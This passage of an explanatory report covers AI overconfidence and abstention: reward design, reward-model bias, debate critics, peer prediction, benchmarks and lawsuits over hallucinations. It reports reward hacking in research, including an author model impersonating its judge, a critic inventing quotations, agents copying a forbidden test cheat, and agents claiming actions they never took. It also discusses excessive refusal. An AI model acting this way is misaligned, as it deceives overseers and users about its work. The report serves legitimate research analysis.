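Newer methods update the reward during training. As Bottman and Oblomkov describe them, TIAR bases the reward for abstaining on the model's current accuracy across its sampled answers, and AWA-RL adjusts that reward as training proceeds. KARL starts with an exploration stage and calibrates abstention only afterward, because its developers found that a fixed three-way reward made early refusals persist.

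Bottman and Oblomkov's schedule rewards risky attempts generously at first, then reduces that reward once the model has improved. On the harder version of their logic task, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. Models trained on the final reward from the start fell to 4–15% before partly recovering. An equivalent schedule for abstention would start with a small penalty for wrong answers and raise it as accuracy improves, but Bottman and Oblomkov did not test this.

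Other researchers have tried to train a single model that adapts to a threshold stated in the prompt, since a risk that is acceptable in a pub quiz may be unacceptable in a hospital. Such instructions have little effect on released models (see the later section on benchmarks), and early attempts at training did little better. Explicit Risk Thresholding produced nearly the same behavior at every threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues' version changed the model's behavior in the right direction, but only slightly.

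*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the first failure largely to GRPO's normalization. When a group has only two different rewards, such as one for abstentions and one for wrong answers, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the penalty. Most groups had only one or two different rewards, so training gave the model almost no reason to treat a threshold of 0.9 differently from one of 0.1.

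They removed the division, but then the largest penalties dominated training and made it unstable. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points. Multiplying all three rewards by 1 − t reduces that penalty to 0.9 without changing when answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know", but using the smaller rewards from the start left the model insensitive to the threshold. They therefore started with the full penalties and gradually moved to the smaller ones.

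As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model raised its abstention rate from about 19% to 49%. The accuracy of its remaining answers rose from about 68% to 81% on average over eight benchmarks. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, but 81% is still below the 90% requested. The shortfall was largest on SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts, where accuracy was on average 38 points below the requested level.

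He and colleagues also compared their method with RLCR, withholding RLCR's answers when its stated confidence was below the threshold. They scored both methods over a range of thresholds t, giving 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. RLCR scored higher with a 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214), and their method scored higher with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 against 0.236). When the researchers required an answer to every question, both methods were about as accurate as training for correctness alone.

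### Excessive abstention and defensive medicine

A model that refuses too often resembles a doctor who orders too many tests. Both avoid a penalty by being cautious, while other people bear the consequences. In the model's case, a user goes without an answer. A reward of 0 for abstaining doesn't account for that loss. If the loss is half as large as the value of a right answer, the developer should score abstentions at −0.5. With a penalty of 4.5 for errors, this would lower the confidence threshold for answering from 0.82 to 0.73.

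Changing the payoffs can work when caution is a sensible response to them. This seems to be the case for doctors, who ordered fewer tests for patients who could not sue. In a collapse like the one Che and colleagues produced, the model loses reward by refusing everything. In the example with easy and hard questions, it earns 0 when it could earn 0.225. A doctor who fears lawsuits over difficult diagnoses has no comparable reason to stop treating patients whose illness is obvious.

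Doctors who practice defensively also continue to see patients and learn how those patients fare. A model that has stopped answering gives training almost no answers to reinforce, so lowering the penalty for wrong answers may only slowly get it to start answering again.

Developers can tell the two kinds of refusal apart by forcing the model to answer the questions it refused. Suppose the threshold is 0.82. If 60% of the forced answers are right and there is no way to tell which ones, the refusals follow from the penalty, and a developer who finds them excessive should lower the penalty. If 95% are right, the penalty didn't justify refusing, and the problem is how training applied it.

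## Training experiments in which an audience or a critic sets the reward

The rewards in the last two sections depended on an answer key. Without one, developers can have people or other models judge responses. Raters resemble an audience deciding whom to believe, and critics resemble peer reviewers. A model can learn to get high scores from either by sounding right, even when it is wrong.

### Raters who never learn the answer

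In Tenney's experiments, boastful candidates lost their advantage only after listeners saw the candidates' scores. People who rate chatbot answers without checking them have no such evidence of accuracy, so they judge a response by how it reads. The reward model, which is trained to predict their choices, then scores a huge number of new responses on the same basis.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive responses were and found that people preferred the assertive ones. Assertiveness also distorted which errors people marked, so asking raters to look for errors doesn't remove its influence.

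Raters may dislike doubt more than they like certainty. In the preference data that *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Some of this aversion may be reasonable, because writers tend to hedge when they don't know the answer.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave one copy of each response a random confidence rating from 7 to 10 and an identical copy a rating from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave higher scores to the copy with the higher rating, even when the preference data marked the response as the worse of a pair.

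Newer reward models are also biased against hedging. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader on a standard benchmark, by comparing answers that began "The answer is..." with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". A good reward model would rank a plain right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. All five preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Hedging the right answer also reduced their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

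### Repairs to the reward model

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections that don't need an answer key. The first trains the reward model further, so that it gives higher scores to high confidence on responses that raters chose and to low confidence on responses they rejected. Compared with ordinary training, this lowered the calibration error of a model based on Llama 3 8B by 6.4 points on grade-school math and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

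The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(c − 0.5),

where r is the score of the response without its confidence rating, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and c is the stated confidence. A response that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. For a response 1 point below average, the gain and loss are reversed.

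This also reduced calibration error, but the formula isn't a proper scoring rule. The adjustment is linear in c, like the linear penalty in the theory section, so when a response's expected score is above average, the model maximizes its reward by claiming certainty. An above-average score also doesn't show that the response is correct, only that the reward model rated it above average.

Fein and colleagues instead edited the reward model's internal calculations. They averaged its internal state over hedged answers and over plain ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. Removing the component along that direction from the internal state for each response before scoring it greatly reduced the bias. All five models then scored plain wording higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where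 they had ranked them incorrectly. The models evidently contained some information about their own reliability that the bias had hidden.

Training a model to avoid another bias can make it overconfident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalized long responses while training a 3-billion-parameter model. Its responses became shorter, but it stated more confidence and got fewer trivia questions right. Without the length penalty, its confidence and accuracy did not change, so training on a reward model doesn't always cause overconfidence. The researchers also reviewed 30 published corrections for reward bias, and none reported enough evidence to show it had removed a bias rather than shifted it elsewhere. They recommend measuring the confidence, length and flattery of the trained model's own responses.

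### AI raters and honest hedging

Replacing human raters with language models doesn't remove the bias against hedged answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most of the AI judges it tested scored answers lower for hedging, even though the hedges didn't change whether the answers were correct.

Developers can instruct an AI rater to penalize confident errors more than hedged ones. A rubric in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) scores answers from 1 to 5, giving 1 to a confident answer that is entirely wrong, 2 to an equally wrong but hedged answer, and 3 to "I don't know". The rater still has to recognize which answers are wrong.

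*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to caption images, with an AI judge checking the claims. Because the judge is lenient toward hedged claims, a model can game it by hedging everything. To discourage this, the reward includes a penalty for hedges beyond a limit based on the caption's length. Each extra hedge cuts the remaining reward by about 10%, and five cut the total by 39%. The penalty applies whether or not the hedges are justified, so an honest caption of a blurry photograph could lose reward too.

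### Training against a simulated listener

If an answer key is available, a developer can use it to teach a model how its wording affects an audience. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, set up a game between two language models:

1. The speaker gives ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions, expressing its confidence in words.
2. A program blanks out the answer in each response, so the listener has to judge the wording.
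3. The listener gives a probability of accepting the response. Anything above the median, 0.66, counts as acceptance.
4. The answer key shows which responses were right. Training then makes the speaker more likely to produce the responses with better outcomes and less likely to produce those with worse ones.

The best outcomes are those in which the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. Rejecting a right answer is worse, and accepting a wrong one is worst. With payoffs of 1, 0 and −1 for these three levels, and a probability p that the answer is right, the expected payoff is 2p − 1 for sounding convincing and 1 − p for sounding doubtful. The speaker should therefore try to convince the listener only if p is above two-thirds. Other payoffs in the same order give different thresholds, but always above one half.

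The researchers then asked five people to accept or reject answers that Mistral 7B gave before and after this training. They left out questions whose answers the people knew.

| Answer | Listener's decision | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right | rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong or missing | accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong or missing | rejected | 10 | 24 |

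The model gave 37 right answers both before and after training, but people accepted about half as many of its wrong answers afterward. Some of the improvement probably came from refusals. In a larger automated test, the model declined to answer under 1% of questions before training and 25% after, although no training example contained a refusal.

The benefit also carried over to a test of common misconceptions, where the share of truthful responses rose from 27% to 55%. A copy of the model trained only to prefer right answers reached 39%.

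This reward penalizes the speaker for persuading the listener of something false, whether through explicit claims or through a confident manner, which Tenney's listeners often forgave. That manner can include an authoritative tone or an invented anecdote. The training also encouraged a confident manner when the speaker was right. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the trained model answered correctly and gave as its reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that users may find this annoying.

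A later experiment on people suggests that it matters a lot which answers are hedged. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers first added hedges only to an AI partner's wrong statements. People's acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct ones barely changed.

The researchers then used the model's uncertainty to choose which statements to hedge, and 69% of the hedged statements were wrong. Hedging reduced acceptance of these errors from 57% to 41%, but it also reduced acceptance of the correct statements from 87% to 49%. The overall changes in this second version were not statistically significant, but hedging in the wrong places can reduce people's trust in a model's correct statements.

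### Scoring the reader's forecast

A listener who can only accept or reject an answer doesn't reward fine distinctions in confidence, and neither does a quiz with a single threshold. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a reader who states probabilities. The model writes a paragraph on a topic, and the reader uses it to forecast the answer to a related question. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer.

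The reward is based on the reader's forecast. Suppose a model thinks a patient has a 60% chance of having condition A and a 40% chance of having B. If it writes that the patient has A, and the reader becomes 99% sure, the expected reward is 0.6 ln 0.99 + 0.4 ln 0.01, or −1.85. If it reports both probabilities and the reader adopts them, the expected reward is −0.67. The model can therefore raise its expected reward by being honest about its doubts.

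This reward can't reinforce expressions of doubt in a model that never produces any. Band and colleagues therefore began by sampling many paragraphs on each topic from Llama 2 7B. Another model merged them into one summary and attached a confidence level to each claim based on how often it appeared. A claim found in 90% of the samples would get about 90% confidence. They trained Llama on these summaries before starting reinforcement learning, in which small models stood in for human readers.

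Human readers made much better calibrated forecasts after reading this model's paragraphs than after reading those of a version trained only for factual accuracy, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement extended to scientific and biomedical questions.

The method also improved biographies, a task the model had not trained on, as judged by an AI system that checked each claim. Part of the gain in accuracy may have come from vagueness, since Band and colleagues note that their models made more correct but imprecise claims. Readers may learn less from such claims.

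### Critics that share the author's errors

Both methods still train the model with an answer key. Without one, a developer might ask a critic whether an answer looks right, but the critic may be fooled by the same things that fooled the answer's author.

In Zhou (2026), *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a 4-billion-parameter model judged its own solutions to grade-school math problems and learned to produce more of those it accepted. The share of solutions it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. By the end, roughly four in five accepted solutions were wrong.

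Other judges fell for many of the same errors:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (Qwen3 4B) | 65% | 91% |
| Larger relative (Qwen3 14B) | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

If the three judges in the last row had made their mistakes independently, they would have unanimously accepted about 47% of the wrong answers after training. The actual figure was 55%, so their mistakes overlapped more than they would by chance. But most of the problem was that each judge accepted so many wrong answers.

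Zhou had limited the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. When the model could reason step by step, it started out right 84% of the time, which left few wrong answers that could be accepted. After training, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 points.

The most effective fix was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. This reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2%, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the answer. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so one that solves 93% of such problems alone can wrongly accept at most 7%. Using the independent judge as the reward also kept the model from learning to fool it. But this works only where a judge can solve the problem and compare answers, which is harder when the answer is a page of advice.

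### Debate before a weaker judge

In debate training, the judge also hears from an opponent. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Google model to play both author and critic on competition mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the task properly.) The author wrote a solution, the critic attacked it, and a weaker model voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The author's reward was r, the fraction of votes in its favor, and the critic's was 1 − r.

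Without a critic, the author learned to influence the judge by using authoritative language and inserting comments that impersonated the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed high, compared with 77.3% for training on the answer key. Sustaining accuracy matters more than raising the peak by two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

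Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It also learned to quibble over the problem's wording. In trials without word limits, it won almost every debate by writing at length, and with an even weaker judge it invented quotations. Letting the author reply helped that judge.

A critic that earns 1 − r gains nothing by admitting that the author is right, so it would also gain nothing by admitting that a hedge was appropriate. Kenton and colleagues scored only final answers, so they didn't test whether debate makes authors more honest about doubt or just more defensive.

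*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lets the critic choose whether to agree or disagree. In that work, according to Kenton and colleagues, debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A critic that can identify wrong solutions may still have trouble convincing a judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the answer key, and it learned to identify wrong solutions accurately. It improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

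### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores a model's answer by how much it helps a third party predict what another model will say, so no one has to judge whether the answer is right. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted the method from research on getting honest reports from people.

Suppose a small "expert" model gives a 30% chance that model B will answer "copper", then raises this to 60% after reading model A's answer. Model A earns ln 0.6 − ln 0.3 = 0.69. If A's answer had lowered the estimate to 15%, A would have lost 0.69. An answer that reveals nothing about B's answer earns nothing. The expert's predictions are scored with a logarithmic rule, so it also does best by reporting its estimates honestly.

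Under the theory's assumptions, no model can gain by lying if the others are honest, and no other stable arrangement gives the models a higher reward. The simplest version assumes that all the models start with the same expectations. Qiu and colleagues show that the result still holds approximately without this assumption if the group of models is large and varied.

One experiment started with an 8-billion-parameter model trained to give deceptive answers. Training it on peer prediction scores restored most of its lost accuracy, although the expert model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. This worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. In separate tests, direct judges did worse than chance at detecting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with a more than 100-fold difference in size.

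Peer prediction rewards models for reporting what they believe, so it can detect lies more easily than mistakes that every model makes. The training experiment used copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which probably share many mistakes. The main theory also doesn't cover models that collude. The experiments scored answers rather than stated confidence, so they don't show that the method would curb honest overconfidence.

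### Teammates who copy a rejected cheat

Critics may also fail to stop bad behavior from spreading to others who see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 AI agents. The experiments concern cheating, not confidence, and the agents learned from what they read rather than from training.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that only a forbidden cheat could pass. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents in teams who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

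Rejecting cheats did little to stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw those cheats in the team's record went on to cheat. This is probably because the record still showed them code that passed the test, even when the reviewer had rejected it. Overconfident claims might spread differently, since copying one doesn't solve a problem that honest work can't.

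Warnings from honest teammates worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat with no warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The effect also depended on timing and official approval. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat carried no label. Results also differed by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

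## How benchmarks, users and courts treat confident errors by released models

After a developer releases a model, testing companies publish scores for its answers, users decide whether to rely on it again, and courts deal with some of the harm its errors cause. The scores are the closest thing a model has to a forecaster's track record. Developers advertise them and use them to choose between versions of a model, so a benchmark's scoring rule can influence training even if nobody uses it as a reward.

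### Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this influence has mostly been harmful. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. They examined ten influential benchmarks from four public leaderboards, covering science, mathematics, programming and other subjects, and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know".

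The exception, WildBench, has an AI grader rate responses from 1 to 10. A response that doesn't help the user gets a 3 or 4, while a fair response with some hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

Two OpenAI models show how this can distort a ranking. The researchers gave both of them SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions.

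| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave 56 more wrong answers per 100 questions. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. It had scored lower on the plain questions because it abstained more often, rather than because it could answer fewer of them correctly.

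### False statements that pretraining leaves behind

Scoring may explain why hallucinations persist, but they first arise in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would produce them even if the training text contained no errors.

Their proof turns a language model into a classifier that labels statements valid or false. For a question with 364 possible wrong answers, such as somebody's birthday, the classifier labels an answer valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. The classifier's test is half valid answers and half randomly chosen wrong ones, so each wrong answer makes up 1/728 of the test. If the classifier mistakes a wrong answer for a valid one, the model produces that answer more than 1/364 of the time. The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

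The classifier can also reject valid answers. The proof covers these mistakes too, as long as the model's probabilities roughly match the training text, which pretraining encourages. The result is

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − two corrections.

If the best possible classifier would be wrong 10% of the time, the model will make false statements about 20% of the time or more, provided that two corrections to this estimate are small. The first is small when a question has many more wrong answers than valid ones, and the second when the model's probabilities fit the text well.

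Classifiers do badly on facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from regularities, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday. For such facts, the proof uses Alan Turing's estimate that the chance of the next item being new is roughly the share of items seen exactly once so far. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get national capitals wrong, because the text mentions them often.

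The proof applies to models that have only been through pretraining. Later training can teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know, but this usually lowers its accuracy score.

### Penalties stated in the question

Kalai and colleagues demonstrated this problem by applying a simple hallucination check to four leading models on SimpleQA. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know".

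They also tried what they call an open rubric, which tells the model how the grader will score errors and abstentions. Their instructions offered partial credit for abstaining, such as 75% of the credit for a right answer. This creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, because in both cases answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

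| Model | Right, no rubric | Wrong, no rubric | Score with stated penalty of 0 | Score with stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

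*Without the check → with it. The shares of wrong answers come from subtracting published scores.*

Without a rubric, the check removed two to four wrong answers for every right answer lost. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. But a developer who looked only at accuracy would see all four models get worse.

With an open rubric, the check improved every score in the table. However, the small gains at a penalty of 0 came from having the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, since abstaining has no benefit when errors aren't penalized. The model could switch procedures because the rubric specified whether to guess.

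At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although it was instructed to answer only if it was more than 75% sure.

The instructions made the models more cautious, but not nearly cautious enough. Abstentions rose with the threshold in all but one case, and stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score at that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18, even without the check.

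People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that questions without a rubric could test whether a model can judge the stakes itself. A model could do well when told the rubric and still guess whenever nobody mentions a penalty. Their scoring also has no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912", which may be more useful than no answer.

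The check takes a lot of computation because it uses the model three times for each question. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, and their argument shifts some of the blame for its models' errors to the tests.

### Recent models on a test that penalizes errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, tests them on difficult factual questions with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the error penalty is 1. When the first version came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the leading models scored only slightly above 0. By late October 2026 the best score was 54, on slightly harder questions.

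| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Score at a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |

*Partly estimated from rounded scores, so the figures may not add up exactly.*

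Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers, and Argon's share was 20 points lower, yet their net scores were the same. The last column shows how the same answers would score with a 3-point penalty for each error, which would put Argon 40 points ahead of Fable 5.1. With a 9-point penalty, Argon would have the highest score of the four models, about 29 points, and both Claude models would be far below zero. The best model therefore depends on how much harm an error does, so no single ranking is right for every user.

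The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Argon, 11% for Carbon, and 50% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 therefore gave wrong answers to half of the questions it didn't get right.

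These rates can change a lot with the questions. On the older set, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon's rate at 15% and Astra's at 51%. The revision removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. Argon's rate then fell to 4%, while Astra's hardly changed. It is unclear why the revision affected the two rates so differently.

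### Changes to the main rankings

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that adding a few tests of uncertainty isn't enough, because models will keep learning to guess if the main scoreboards reward lucky guesses. At least one major ranking has now changed its benchmarks. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the ten benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, and added AA-Omniscience.

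AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of version 5 of the index, with 10 percentage points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucinations (Artificial Analysis, 2026). This weighting is enough to discourage blind guessing on that test. If Gemini 4 Carbon had guessed on every question it left unanswered or answered only in part, and had got a tenth of them right, its accuracy would have risen by about 4 points, adding 0.4 points to its index score. But the rest of its guesses would have been wrong, raising its hallucination rate from 11% to 100% and lowering its index score by about 4.5 points. Carbon led the index by a single point, so it would have lost first place.

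The other 85% of the index mostly measures whether models answer correctly or complete their tasks. In its coding test, FrontierCode 2.0, an attempt that fails any blocking check scores 0. An agent that admitted it couldn't fix the program would presumably also score 0, so submitting doubtful code instead wouldn't lower its score.

Artificial Analysis has a separate index that includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, with an added option to decline. Its version of a legal benchmark by Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

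### Users who rely on confident answers

Benchmark graders already know the answers, but users often ask a question because they don't.

In a 2025 study, Mark Steyvers and co-authors had people read language models' answers and explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even though the answers were no more accurate. People's estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence.

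Expressions of doubt in a model's answers can also improve people's decisions. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and co-authors, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

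People lose trust when they discover a confident error. In a 2023 study, Shehzaad Dhuliawala and co-authors had people bet on an AI system's answers and then showed them the results. A few confident but wrong answers substantially reduced people's trust, which recovered very slowly. Listeners in Tenney's experiments had a similar reaction to partners who had boasted in words.

Users can react too strongly to a model's errors. In a 2015 study, Berkeley Dietvorst and co-authors found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Even a calibrated model will sometimes be wrong, so if users abandon a model after every visible error, a model whose errors are hidden has an advantage over an accurate one whose errors are visible.

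People in these experiments found out about errors without having to look for them, but errors are harder to see when people hand whole tasks to AI agents. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 73 experienced users of such agents, each of whom rated five of 23 kinds of failure. Of the 17 who rated unwarranted confidence, 13 had experienced it. Users considered the most serious failures the hardest to notice.

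Participants also had trouble remembering failures. Before showing any examples, the researchers asked them to describe a time an agent had let them down, and only about half described a specific failure. How often people recalled each kind of failure was unrelated to how often they recognized it from a description. For example, 13 of 16 people had experienced excessive flattery or apology, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Users' memories are therefore a poor substitute for a scored track record.

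Mittal and colleagues also analyzed 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 descriptions of failures. Unwarranted confidence accounted for 3.6% of these. Another 10.3% described agents that reported doing things they had not done, such as updating a file. These figures show what people complain about rather than how often the failures happen, because users can't complain about a false report they believed.

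### Lawyers who cite invented cases

A lawyer who relies on an invented citation is more likely to be caught, because opposing lawyers and judges look up the cases. The first widely reported penalty came in 2023, when a judge fined two New York lawyers $5,000. They had filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and had stood by the decisions after the court questioned them.

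Fines of a few thousand dollars have been common since then, but some courts have gone much further. In 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were fabricated. The same year, a retired judge overseeing part of a federal case ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 over invented cases that he said had nearly persuaded him. A federal judge in Alabama also removed three lawyers from a case that year and publicly reprimanded them, reasoning that fines were evidently not deterring others.

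The number of cases supports her view. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-invented citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one, the court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions over 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. These figures call for some caution because the article's headline rate of 4.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon differs from the 11% that Artificial Analysis published.

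If the count is roughly right, the tracker added about 1,400 cases in one year, seven times as many as in all the years before. But lawyers also used AI more, and courts got better at spotting invented cases. If the number of filings written with AI grew more than sevenfold, the share with invented citations could have fallen. The tracker can't show whether it did, because it doesn't count filings whose citations were real. It also can't show how many more cases there would have been without sanctions.

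Ordinary fines may be too low to make checking citations worthwhile. Suppose a lawyer needs two hours, worth $600, to check every citation in a brief, and an unchecked brief has a 3% chance of leading to a fine. A $5,000 fine would cost the lawyer $150 on average, so a lawyer who thought only about money would skip the check unless the fine exceeded $20,000. In practice lawyers also risk their reputations and licenses, but people who represent themselves have no license to lose.

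All of these penalties fall on whoever filed the document. The company whose model invented the cases pays nothing, but it may lose customers if lawyers switch to a more reliable product. This risk gives companies selling legal AI a reason to compete on accuracy. Harvey's benchmark, in which one material hallucination forfeits all credit, fits this incentive.

### Developers' liability for false statements

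People have also tried to hold developers directly responsible. In 2023 ChatGPT gave a journalist an invented accusation that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had displayed a warning that it could make mistakes and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. The court also found that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he was harmed.

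Under this reasoning, a general warning counts in a developer's favor, though it does little for calibration. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" applies equally to an answer that names a national capital and one that invents a crime, so it doesn't help readers tell them apart. A developer who wants only to avoid liability can add the warning to every page and leave the model as confident as before.

Other cases may turn out differently. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in 2025 because its AI falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and Meta settled within months. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google the same year over an AI summary stating that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says it lost customers as a result. A business that can document lost sales can prove harm more easily than Walters could.

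Businesses that use a chatbot can be liable too. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because the chatbot on its website had wrongly told him he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The correct policy was on another page of the website, but the tribunal saw no reason why the passenger should have doubted the chatbot.

US states have begun to sue as well. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints include dangerous medical advice and encouragement of delusions, both of which can involve confident falsehoods. But they also concern suicide and violence, so even if a penalty were large, it would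 be unclear how much of it was for overconfidence. OpenAI says that it has industry-leading protections for younger users.

The European Union's new product liability directive removes one obstacle that Walters faced, because injured people don't have to prove negligence. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects. Courts may also presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that go on sale after that date.

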